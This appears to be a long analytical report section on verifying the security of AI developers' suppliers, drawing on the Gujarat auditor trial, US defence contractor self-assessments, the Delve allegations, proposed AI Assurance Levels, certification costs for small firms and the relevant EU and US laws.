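LiteLLM and Fireworks AI had advertised security certificates before thieves got in. Either a supplier in this position had the certified controls and they were not enough, or it passed the audit without them. To find out how often firms pass without the controls, someone has to repeat the auditors' work and compare the results. Researchers did this in a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India. There seems to be no similar trial of security auditors, so the evidence on security comes mainly from reviews and surveys of US defence contractors, and from a leak of audit reports.

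### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams need recertification every two years, and an audit firm can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and can lose its licence for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

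Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The new rules made four changes:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.
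2. **Central payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the result. This covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit.
3. **Repeat checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

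Near the end of the trial, the researchers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without telling those auditors in advance. The percentages below are calculated from the trial's published estimates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the repeat checks | About 56% | About 62% |
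| Difference, or false passes | 29 points | 5 points |
| Share of passes that were false | About one in three | About one in twelve |

The new rules therefore cut false passes by about 80%. The true number of false passes may be somewhat higher under both systems, because any plant that the auditors wrongly failed would cancel out a false pass in these totals.

Results for airborne dust were worse. Under the old rules, auditors passed 93% of plants on dust, while the repeat checks found 59% over the limit, so more than half of the passes were false. The auditors also placed a suspiciously high share of plants just under the limit, 73% compared with 19% in the repeat checks. Cleaning up before scheduled visits is unlikely to have put so many plants just below the limit, though it could explain some of the gap between the two sets of readings.

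Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by a research network the researchers belong to, puts the fall at 28%. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Penalties help explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than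 1.5 times the limit.

A second experiment tested whether more inspections would help. Inspectors increased their visits from about two to four a year and cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly, according to preliminary results in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced the first three together. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that it made their reports more accurate, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so there was no comparison group. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the repeat checks might start colluding with the auditors. In 2015, Gujarat began assigning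 auditors at random across the state, using software that leaves neither the regulator nor the auditor any choice.

### What carries over to security audits

Suppliers choose and pay the auditors who write their SOC 2 reports and the bodies that issue their ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. An auditor who reports many failures may lose the client, and one who does little testing can offer a lower price. Security auditors need licences or accreditation, but similar requirements did not prevent false passes in Gujarat.

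The trial's numbers do not carry over to security audits, and nobody knows whether the share of false passes there is nearer to one in three or one in a hundred. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a market with a few large auditors may work better because each has a valuable reputation to protect, but they add that even very concentrated markets have not kept reporting reliable. A developer might therefore trust a large accounting firm more than one it has never heard of, without treating the firm's name as proof that the audit is sound.

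Pollution is also easier to recheck than security, because two people who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, while two competent auditors can disagree about whether a risk assessment is adequate. Repeat checks would work best on controls that leave records. If an auditor reported that a labelling firm had closed accounts on time for a sample of 25 people who had left, a second auditor could look up the same 25 in the login system. The second auditor should also choose some new names, since a firm can fix the items it knows an auditor has sampled, as a few firms did with their devices in Cyber Essentials Plus.

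Rechecking even a modest share of reports would make it risky for auditors to file false ones. If a certification scheme rechecked 20% of reports at random, an auditor who filed five false reports would have a 67% chance of having at least one of them rechecked, and an auditor who filed ten would have an 89% chance.

Randomly assigning auditors is harder to copy. A security auditor needs time to learn a compute provider's systems, and each new auditor is another outsider who sees how they work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where the work is this complex. One developer also can't easily impose random assignment on a supplier with hundreds of other customers. A certification scheme or a group of developers could do so if they agreed on who would pay into the central pool.

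In Gujarat, the plants that cut pollution after audits became more accurate were mostly those facing closure. Likewise, a supplier that expects its customers to ignore the exceptions in its audit report has little reason to fix them, even if the auditor is honest.

### Defence contractors who assessed themselves

For years, the US defence department relied on contractors that bid for work with sensitive information to state that they met SP 800-171, and government assessors checked only some of them, according to the Federal Register.

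The department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, examined some of these firms in 2019. Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a summary by NDIA, a defence industry association. The auditors selected 26 firms with contracts worth at least $1 million, but only nine had contracts that suited the audit.

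The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found deficiencies at all nine contractors it assessed. These included problems with multi-factor authentication, weak passwords, unfixed known flaws, and poor oversight of outside companies that protected the contractors' networks. Most of these problems involved basic controls. If the nine had been a random sample of all contractors, the result would suggest, at the 95% confidence level, that no more than about 28% of contractors were free of deficiencies.

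Inside Defense reported that the defence agencies that hired these firms had no process for verifying their controls. In another audit, the Inspector General found that contractors doing military research were also failing to protect sensitive information.

The department introduced two remedies in 2020, a common scoring method and CMMC, through the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020). Under the scoring method, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most of the requirements it doesn't meet, so scores can fall below zero. CMMC was meant to add outside assessors, but a 2021 revision reduced its levels from five to three and let more firms assess themselves, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). With the second phase suspended, the department again relies mainly on contractors' own scores.

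Surveys suggest that many of these scores are wrong. Defense and Munitions reported on one conducted before CMMC took effect. In it, 75% of contractors claimed to comply based on a self-assessment, but only 21% had adopted multi-factor authentication, which the rules require. If the same firms answered both questions, at least 54% of respondents claimed to comply without having adopted multi-factor authentication.

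Defence contractors' average self-assessed score rose from −25 in 2022 to +51 in 2026, according to a survey by CyberSheath, which sells them compliance services (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The survey also found that 63% now had multi-factor authentication. But the share with high confidence in their score fell from 89% to 65% in a single year, which Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) describes as a fall in confidence that the scores were accurate. Contractors preparing for an outside assessment may have discovered that they had misunderstood some requirements, in which case many of the earlier errors were honest.

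Firms seem to prepare when they expect an outside assessment, but some still fall short. In a survey reported by MeriTalk, 63% of contractors that had an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. A random group of contractors would probably do worse, because these firms were assessed early and 97% of them had paid for help to prepare.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of contractors' own scores with the scores assessors later gave them. Such a comparison would be the closest equivalent to the Gujarat repeat checks. The department could probably make one, because contractors file their scores with it and a government centre assesses some of the firms. The centre also assesses private firms that want to become CMMC assessors, according to DCMA, the defence agency that runs it. No government body does this for SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001.

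Self-assessments from an AI developer's suppliers are likely to be less reliable than those from defence contractors. A defence contractor that overstates its security can face a fraud claim under the False Claims Act, as in the $13 million settlement of November 2026. That law covers claims on government money, so a labelling firm that exaggerates its security to a private customer risks only its contract and perhaps an ordinary lawsuit.

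### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps firms prepare for security audits, and it handled LiteLLM's SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certification. In March 2026, days before the malicious LiteLLM releases, an anonymous writer accused Delve of faking its customers' compliance (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer claims to work for one of those customers and to have investigated with people at several others.

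The article relies partly on a leak in December 2025, when, according to deepdelver, a publicly accessible spreadsheet exposed customers' audit reports and a few hundred customers received an email about it. Deepdelver alleges that the reports were identical across customers, and that Delve had produced the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review. More than 99% of customers over six months allegedly used two audit firms, which deepdelver accuses of signing whatever they received.

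The writer, who used the software, also says it offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had not happened, ten standard risks in place of a risk assessment, and a public page that listed security measures before the customer had done any work. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, but eventually offered it for $6,000 with ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, the testers would earn only $30 an hour. Audit prices in Gujarat were also often too low to cover the work.

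According to its accuser, deepdelver, Delve denied everything when customers asked about the leak and blamed jealous competitors. Deepdelver has reasons to present the evidence as damning, and some of the alleged facts could have innocent explanations.

| Allegation | Possible innocent explanation | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different customers' reports were identical | Auditors reuse standard wording for common tests | Identical results, or the same mistakes, in sections that should differ |
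| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance | The software prepared a draft for the auditors to correct | Dated drafts and the auditors' own working papers |
| Customers submitted invented records | The records were examples for customers to edit | Calendars and system logs from the dates in the records |
| Public pages listed controls that customers lacked | The pages described planned controls | The customers' settings when the pages went online |

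Anyone can compare the text of the leaked reports to help check the first allegation. But an investigator would need the working papers to establish what an auditor did before signing. An anonymous article is not a substitute for a finding by a court, an accounting regulator or an accreditation body.

LiteLLM, at least, is renewing its SOC 2 Type II report and ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, its chief executive, Dholakia, says the company is working with Vanta, another compliance software firm, and looking for independent auditors to verify the results. The notice does not mention Delve or describe the earlier documents as false. It announces only the start of the process, so a developer should ask to see the new report and certificate.

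Choosing the auditors separately matters more than changing the software. Under the accounting profession's independence rules, whoever puts controls in place can't also judge whether they work. A software firm may collect evidence for an auditor, but the auditor has to design the tests and reach the conclusions.

Suppliers can also be complicit. The writer's own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and it used the misleading public page to help close deals. A developer therefore can't rely on a supplier to notice or report that its audit was too easy. The developer can check that the accounting firm is licensed and that the certification body is accredited. It can also pick one control in the report and ask the supplier to demonstrate it live, for example by showing when it closed the accounts of the last five people who left.

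### False audits and audits that miss the attack

The LiteLLM breach does not show that the company's audits were false. An honest auditor could have tested every control LiteLLM listed, found them all working, and never examined how the company chose or updated the security scanner that apparently let the attackers in. An auditor who tests nothing can also sign a report on a company that happens to be secure.

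A certificate shows that a supplier can resist a particular attack only if the audit covers a control that would stop the attack and that control exists. Suppose an audit covers controls against 40% of the attacks a supplier faces, and a third of its passes are false, as in Gujarat. If every control that exists works, a pass means protection against about 27% of the attacks. Completely honest auditing would raise this to 40%. Doubling the coverage alone would raise it to 53%, and doing both would raise it to 80%.

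These numbers are invented, apart from the Gujarat figure. Independent auditors and repeat checks reduce false passes, but the developer has to ask for other controls to close gaps in coverage. LiteLLM's new auditors could remove the doubt about whether its controls exist, but they will test its defences against another compromised scanner only if LiteLLM includes those defences in its controls.

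### The AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an ordinary audit report can't easily tell how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear for audits of AI developers. A higher AAL means the auditor's conclusions rest on stronger evidence, whereas a higher level on RAND's SL1 to SL5 scale means the developer is more secure. An AAL-2 audit could therefore establish with good confidence that a developer's security is poor.

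| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can conclude | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company provides | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up, if that information is accurate | Yes; this matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Something about risks across the company as well as in one system | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
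| AAL-3 | The relevant systems and processes across the company, with fewer assumptions | More about the whole company, but without ruling out serious deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is hiding something important | That no deception large enough to change the result has taken place | No |

The non-public information could include the model's internals, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team might examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

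The paper also proposes ways to reduce the conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The paper calls for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but the Gujarat trial remains much better evidence that such a change can work. Some of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations that test AI systems, which could gain from more demand for audits.

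Audit conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed. For instance, a SOC 2 report on a build process would lapse when the supplier replaced its build service, even if the report was only a month old.

### Whether the levels could apply to suppliers

Besides theft, auditors applying the levels would examine misuse of the models, unintended behaviour and harm to users, which matter little for a supplier that labels data or rents out servers. Only the information security part would be useful for most suppliers, and a developer would have to adapt it.

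At a data contractor, an audit similar to AAL-1 might rely on screenshots and lists of accounts that the contractor prepared. In an audit closer to AAL-2, the auditor would get read-only access to the login system, choose the sample and interview some annotators without a manager present. The contractor would then find it much harder to pass with invented records. The audit need not take much longer, because exporting a list of accounts directly can be quicker than waiting for someone to take screenshots.

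The case for the higher levels is stronger for compute providers, since they hold the weights and have the most to hide if something goes wrong. Remote attestation removes the need to trust a provider's word about a machine's software, but neither it nor any other current method can rule out deception across a whole company. If a provider claimed AAL-4 in 2026, its auditor could not yet deliver that level of assurance.

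A ten-person software firm could not host a large audit team, but it has less to examine. An auditor with access to its code repository and build service could see directly who can publish a release and which outside tools run during a build, the two questions that mattered at LiteLLM.

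## What verification costs small firms and what help exists

An assessment can cost a small supplier nearly as much as a large one, even though there is less to examine. The US defence department estimates that an outside CMMC Level 2 assessment costs a small firm $101,752 and a larger one $112,345 (Federal Register, 2024). The assessor's fee is less than half of either amount. The rest pays for people to gather evidence and answer the assessor's questions. Neither figure includes the cost of fixing any shortcomings.

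### Cyber Essentials

The basic British certificate is much cheaper. IASME's *The Benefits of Certification* lists four fees based on the number of employees, from £320 to £600 before tax. Firms pay the fee every year.

The fee is only part of the cost. Pye Tait Consulting, which also ran the 2024 impact evaluation, surveyed 528 current certificate holders and 47 former ones for its *Process Evaluation of the Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2023). The survey covered the total cost (including the fee, the work needed to qualify and any new equipment) and the number of working days a yearly renewal took.

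| Employees | Fee in 2026, before tax | Average total cost, 2023 survey | Average staff time for a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | £320 | £1,894 | 4 days |
| 10 to 49 | £440 | £4,741 | 6 days |
| 50 to 249 | £500 | £6,267 | 10 days |
| 250 or more | £600 | £31,459 | 23 days |

The current fee would be about 17% of the total cost for the smallest firms and 2% for the largest. Large firms spend more overall but less per employee. The smallest firms have at most nine staff, so their average cost is at least £210 per employee, while for firms with 250 or more staff it is at most £126.

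These averages are rough. The most common answer was £1,000, so a few expensive cases pull the averages up. The study also gives an overall average of £4,941, which is lower than its averages for both current holders (£8,360) and former holders (£9,419). The three figures can't all be right if they describe the same answers, so the figures by firm size are safer to use.

The low fee also limits how much checking an assessor can do. When a firm with fewer than ten staff applies through IASME's website, IASME pays £110 of the £320 to the certification body that marks the answers. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials Supply Chain Playbook*, a guide for companies that want their suppliers to get certified, prices an adviser's time at £120 an hour. At that rate, £110 buys 55 minutes. An assessor could spot missing or contradictory answers in that time, but would struggle to investigate one that was false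 but plausible.

Cyber Essentials Plus has no set price. NBCC's *The Cyber Essentials Scheme*, a police web page for businesses, lists the price only as available on request. In July, one seller, Forensic Control (2026), advertised the Plus audit at £1,350 for up to nine users and £1,600 for 10 to 49, before tax. Buying the Cyber Essentials and Cyber Essentials Plus certificates together cost £1,800 for the smaller group and £2,250 for the larger.

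### CMMC

The defence department's estimates separate the assessor's fee from the firm's other costs. The table's fourth column includes the cost of the statement of compliance that a senior official makes after the assessment. The last column gives the cost of repeating that statement in each year that has no full assessment.

| Assessment | Firm | Assessor's fee | Staff time and outside IT help | Fixing systems | Yearly statement |
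|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, self-assessed | Small | None | $34,277 | Not included | $1,459 |
| Level 2, self-assessed | Larger | None | $43,403 | Not included | $2,712 |
| Level 2, outside assessor | Small | $31,234 | $70,518 | Not included | $1,459 |
| Level 2, outside assessor | Larger | $52,056 | $60,289 | Not included | $2,712 |
| Level 3, on top of Level 2 | Small | None; the government assesses | $9,050 | $2.7 million, then $490,000 a year | $1,876 |

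The department estimates that a small firm using an outside assessor spends more on staff and IT help than a larger one, although its network is simpler. The estimate is higher because the department assumes that small firms hire an outside IT company at about $260 an hour, while larger firms use their own specialists at $36 to $97 an hour. The small firm buys 176 hours of this help for about $45,800, which is more than it pays the assessor. Its director, who in a ten-person firm may also be the main salesperson or programmer, spends another 126 hours on the assessment, or about three working weeks.

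Because of the same assumption, the department estimates that even the simplest level costs small firms more than larger ones. DefenseScoop reported the estimates for a yearly Level 1 self-assessment as nearly $6,000 for a small firm and about $4,000 for a larger one.

The actual cost of Level 2 could be much higher than the department's estimates. They leave out the cost of meeting SP 800-171 because the department's contractors should have done so by the end of 2017. An AI supplier that has never worked for the department may still have to pay for that work. The estimates also assume that a firm passes on its first attempt, but more than a third of the assessed contractors in the survey reported by MeriTalk did not. They are based on assumed hours and pay rates, and the department says that supply and demand will determine what assessors charge.

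The department estimated the cost of improvements only for Level 3, where a small firm's initial improvements cost about 300 times as much as the assessment. The ratio would be lower for ordinary controls, because Level 3 is designed to resist state-backed intruders and applies to few contractors. Even so, a developer that offers to pay only for a supplier's audit may be covering a small part of the total cost.

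### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 has an official price, because the bodies that publish the criteria do not set the auditors' fees. Most published SOC 2 prices come from companies that sell audits or compliance software. These prices often leave out staff time, and it can be hard to tell whether they include the accounting firm's fee. Delve's alleged price cuts also suggest that a quoted price may mean little.

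*How do you become cyber certified*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, gives a cost range for ISO/IEC 27001 certification of about £6,000 for the smallest businesses to £30,000 for large ones, but does not separate the auditor's fee from the cost of other work. A developer asking a supplier for either document should therefore get quotes that list preparation, the audit, any penetration test and the following year's audit separately.

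ICAEW adds that some industries accept a cheaper alternative from small companies, the audited version of the IASME Cyber Assurance certificate. According to IASME, the firm must also hold Cyber Essentials, which costs the same as the unaudited first level of Cyber Assurance. A firm with fewer than ten staff would therefore pay £640 before tax for the two, and more for the audit. This saves money only if the supplier's customers accept the certificate, and American developers may not have heard of it.

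### The same bill at two suppliers

The department estimates that an outside Level 2 assessment and the yearly statements cost a small firm $104,670 over three years, or $34,890 a year. The table applies this cost to two suppliers, each with an assumed profit of 10% of revenue.

| | $2 million in yearly revenue | $200 million in yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly bill | $34,890 | $34,890 |
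| Share of revenue | 1.7% | 0.017% |
| Share of profit | 17% | 0.17% |

Most of the cost comes in the first year, when the smaller supplier would spend about 5% of its revenue. The larger supplier would probably pay somewhat more than the table shows, but even the department's estimate for larger firms is only 0.02% of that supplier's revenue.

At a 10% profit margin, a supplier needs about $349,000 a year in extra sales to pay for the assessment. A labelling firm with a $100,000 contract would lose money if it got assessed only to keep that customer. It could raise its price or give up the contract. If the developer accepts a self-assessment, the firm also has a reason to rate its own security too generously.

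Verification is a heavier burden for small firms because much of the work is the same at any size. Whether the firm has ten employees or a thousand, someone has to read the standard, write the policies, choose a login system and learn what counts as evidence. In its reply to small firms' complaints, the defence department points out that a single sensitive document needs the same protection as many. This is reasonable for security, since a thief may need only one file, but a firm that handles one document has much less revenue to pay for that protection.

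### Several customers, several questionnaires

A supplier with several customers may have to prove the same thing repeatedly. Suppose a labelling firm has 12 customers, and each sends a yearly questionnaire that takes 15 hours to answer. The firm would spend 180 hours a year on them, more than a month of one person's work. One customer may ask whether "all privileged users" have a second proof of identity, and another may ask whether "all remote access" requires it. The firm can't copy its answer from one to the other because the two questions cover different accounts.

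A shared certificate could remove much of this work. If five developers each send their own questionnaire to the same 200 suppliers, the suppliers have to complete 1,000 forms. They would need only 200 certificates, one per supplier, if all five developers accepted the same certification. The NCSC playbook recommends that customers align their questionnaires with the Cyber Essentials controls and accept the certificate as proof of those answers. IASME also has a search tool that lets customers check up to 5,000 suppliers at once.

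The saving depends on customers dropping the questions that the certificate covers. If they ask for the certificate and keep the full questionnaire, the supplier's costs go up. Customers will always need to ask some questions, because no general certificate shows where a contractor stores a particular developer's grading guide.

### Awareness, uptake and reasons for leaving

Many small firms have never considered getting certified. For the process evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting telephoned 74 organisations that had never held Cyber Essentials, and 64% had not heard of it. When asked what would make them consider it, 58% chose a requirement in a contract they wanted and 47% chose a customer's requirement. The sample is small and excludes current users, so it does not show how well known the scheme is among British firms.

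Few of the smallest firms get Cyber Essentials certificates. According to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, firms with fewer than ten staff received 35% of the basic certificates issued in the year to March 2025, or about 13,000. Britain has more than a million businesses with one to nine employees, so about 1% of firms that size got one.

The smallest firms often get certified to win work. In the process evaluation, 40% of 179 such firms gave a public contract as their main reason, while 10% mainly wanted to improve their own security, compared with 28% of 104 large organisations. Cost also matters more to the smallest firms, with 32% calling it very important in their decision, compared with 11% of large organisations.

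The most common reason for letting a certificate lapse was that keeping up with changing controls was too hard. About 13 of the 47 former holders gave this reason, while 11 found the scheme too expensive and 9 found it too time-consuming. The survey took place about a year after the largest rule change since the scheme began, which probably made the first reason more common than usual. With so few former holders, the order of the three reasons could also be due to chance.

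Among current and former holders of all sizes, 38% found the controls themselves difficult to meet, and the figure was slightly higher among both the smallest and the largest organisations. The consultants say large organisations struggle because their networks are complicated, and the smallest because they often have no IT specialist. The British government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* found that medium-sized businesses short of resources also tend to leave security to one person, a small team or an outside company.

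Firms without a specialist often turn to their certification body for help. Two-thirds of the current and former holders needed help during certification, and of those who said where they got it, 53% had asked their certification body. This is convenient for a small firm, but some of the officials and industry representatives interviewed questioned whether the same body should advise a firm and then mark its answers.

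Small American contractors may also face a shortage of assessors. The Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, warned that they could be last in the queue. In a later rule, the Federal Register (2025) estimated that CMMC would affect about 338,000 firms, 68% of them small. This number is a guess, because the department does not track subcontractors and assumed five for every bidder. The suspension of the second phase has eased the pressure for now, except where a prime contractor still demands an outside assessment.

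### Public support

Governments offer small firms several kinds of help, but many programmes are meant for particular industries or for defence work, and funding rounds open and close. A supplier should therefore confirm that it qualifies before relying on any programme.

| Help | What the firm gets | Who qualifies | Whether AI suppliers can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance with Cyber Essentials, UK | £25,000 of cover and round-the-clock help after an attack | UK organisations with turnover under £20 million that certify the whole organisation | Yes, on the same terms |
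| Cyber Advisor scheme, UK | 30 free minutes with an adviser, then paid help | Small and medium-sized organisations | Yes |
| Funded Cyber Essentials Programme, UK | 20 hours of free expert help | Some small organisations in high-risk sectors | Firms that develop AI appear to have qualified in a past round; labelling firms may not |
| Secure Innovation security reviews, UK | A subsidised review by an outside consultant | Young technology companies in sensitive fields | Probably, if they develop AI |
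| Manufacturing Extension Partnership, US | Advice on security standards, usually for a fee | Smaller manufacturers | Makers of servers or cooling equipment, but normally not labelling or software firms |
| National Security Agency services, US | Free scans for flaws, blocking of malicious websites and threat warnings | Firms with defence contracts or access to the department's non-public information | Only those with defence work |
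| Digital innovation hubs and national grants, EU | Free or subsidised advice, and in some countries money for improvements | Mostly small and medium-sized firms, under rules that vary by country | Often |

For a firm without security staff, the most useful part of the British insurance may be the incident response team, which provides technical and legal help. Firms must certify their whole organisation to qualify, which also discourages them from certifying only a small part of it. But £25,000 would cover little of a developer's loss from a stolen dataset. The insurer's claims figures, discussed earlier, do not show whether the cover helps firms recover.

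The funded British programme directly addresses the shortage of expertise. Twenty hours of advice would cost £2,400 at the rate in the NCSC playbook, more than the smallest firms' average total spending in the 2023 survey. The first places went to groups such as small charities and legal-aid firms. It is unclear whether any remain for AI firms at the end of 2026, so a supplier would need to ask IASME.

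There is little evidence about how well any of this support works. In the process evaluation, 68% of small and medium-sized organisations expected the Cyber Advisor scheme to be helpful, but it was new and few could have used it. Among former certificate holders, 21% said the support they had received was unhelpful, compared with 7% of current holders. Poor support may have led some firms to give up certification, or firms that had already struggled may have judged the support more harshly. No public study appears to have compared breaches at firms that received free help with those at similar firms that did not.

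Most of a developer's suppliers would find it hard to get the American services. A contractor that labels data only for private developers has no defence contract and makes no physical product, so it qualifies for neither programme in the table. The US cyber security agency, CISA, has offered free vulnerability scanning to a wider group that includes critical infrastructure, which may cover some compute providers.

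Ireland has used grants to subsidise an outside security review and then some of the improvements the review recommends. This suits small firms better than subsidising a certificate alone, because fixing systems can cost more than checking them.

### Support from customers

A developer can also buy help for its suppliers. The NCSC playbook describes three options: vouchers towards the certification fee, extra hours with an adviser, and a package of 20 hours of remote support that takes the supplier through Cyber Essentials Plus. In NCSC's experience, customers see large improvements only when they require the certificate, and promoting it to a few suppliers has a limited effect.

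These options work best for British suppliers. The playbook acknowledges that the certification scheme is centred on the UK, and advises customers to ask foreign suppliers for the same controls but check them another way. A developer using a labelling firm in Kenya or the Philippines, for example, could pay a local assessor to test the five controls.

A ready-made secure workspace can save a small firm more than a voucher, because it reduces what the firm has to protect. The developer or a specialist company runs a locked-down remote desktop, which keeps the developer's files off the supplier's own machines. Those machines can then stay out of the assessment's scope, as they can under CMMC Level 2.

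Suppose a 40-person firm has ten people on a sensitive project. If they use the workspace, the firm mainly has to manage ten accounts, train those ten people and remove access when someone leaves. Otherwise, it might have to bring all 40 laptops, its email and its file storage up to the standard. One assessment of the workspace can also serve many suppliers, so they don't each have to pay for an assessment of the same controls.

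The Office of Advocacy argued that such separate areas, known as enclaves, help small subcontractors most when a large prime contractor creates them, and it asked the defence department to encourage this. The department refused to make prime contractors create enclaves. It also rejected a proposal to share sensitive information only through platforms it hosted. It expects outside service providers to offer affordable versions instead. The Federal Register gives no estimate of what an enclave would cost or save, so a developer would have to compare quotes for one with the price of assessing each supplier.

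A workspace doesn't suit every supplier. A software supplier's main risk is malicious code in its next release, and the supplier can't do all its work inside one customer's workspace. A compute provider stores the data itself. Even at a data contractor, a thief who takes over a worker's laptop may be able to use the open session. If five developers each require their own workspace, the contractor must also manage five sets of accounts and rules, much as it now deals with five questionnaires.

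## Who should pay for verification

Suppliers usually pay for their own certificates and audits, then try to recover the cost through their prices. European and American laws place most security duties on AI developers or on operators of important services, who pass some of these duties on to suppliers by contract. A supplier can therefore be paying for protection that mainly benefits its customers and the public, so it has little reason to buy as much as they need.

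### Where the law puts the duty

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Many of its security measures concern unreleased model weights, such as keeping a register of every device and location that stores them, limiting entry to data centres, and running background checks on employees and contractors who could get access. A developer that rents its machines can't do all this without its compute provider, so its contract with the provider is likely to include these measures.

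The code has less effect on other suppliers. Outside evaluators need "appropriate" security protocols. Developers should check training data for tampering, but none of the listed measures specifically protects grading instructions at a data contractor. The code calls for independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a developer with a strong security team may decide it needs none. According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, developers must also specify which attackers their measures should stop. They could usefully give suppliers the same information.

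The code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the Act in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

NIS2, an EU directive on cyber security, covers operators in sectors such as energy and health, as well as many cloud and data centre companies. It does not cover a developer just because the developer trains AI models. The directive requires the organisations it covers to manage security in their relationships with "direct suppliers or service providers" (quoted in Grigorovich, *Supply Chain Security Under NIS2*, 2026). A compute provider would therefore have to consider the landlord of its data centre, but the directive does not directly require it to check the firm that supplies the landlord's guards. DLA Piper's *NIS2 directive explained* (2025) points out that compliance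 may still mean renegotiating contracts or dropping a weak supplier.

EU countries had until October 2024 to turn NIS2 into national law, and many missed the deadline. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden*. Eurosmart (2026), an industry association, was still commenting on the proposal in June.

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. All three texts list ten topics for the framework, including how the developer secures unreleased weights, but not supplier security. A developer can choose whether to promise supplier checks in its framework, but must keep the promise if it makes one. Hosting someone else's model does not make a company a frontier developer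 in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The reporting duties also miss most thefts from suppliers. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* count stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death, bodily injury or a wider catastrophe. If a thief copied a frontier model from a compute provider's disks, the developer would usually have no duty to report it under these laws.

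Of the three, only Illinois requires an independent audit, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement from an earlier draft, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The Illinois auditor examines the developer each year and assesses its internal controls, including who is responsible for making sure contractors follow the rules, but does not have to inspect the contractors themselves.

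| Rule | Who has the duty | Reach to suppliers | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers that choose to follow it | Data centres, contractors with access to weights, evaluators | Only if internal expertise is inadequate | Voluntary; enforcement of the underlying rules began in August |
| NIS2 | Operators in listed sectors, including many compute providers | Direct suppliers | Varies by country and type of operator | Some countries were late to adopt it; amendments proposed in January |
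| California SB 53 | Developers | No explicit duty to check suppliers | No required audit | In force since January 2026 |
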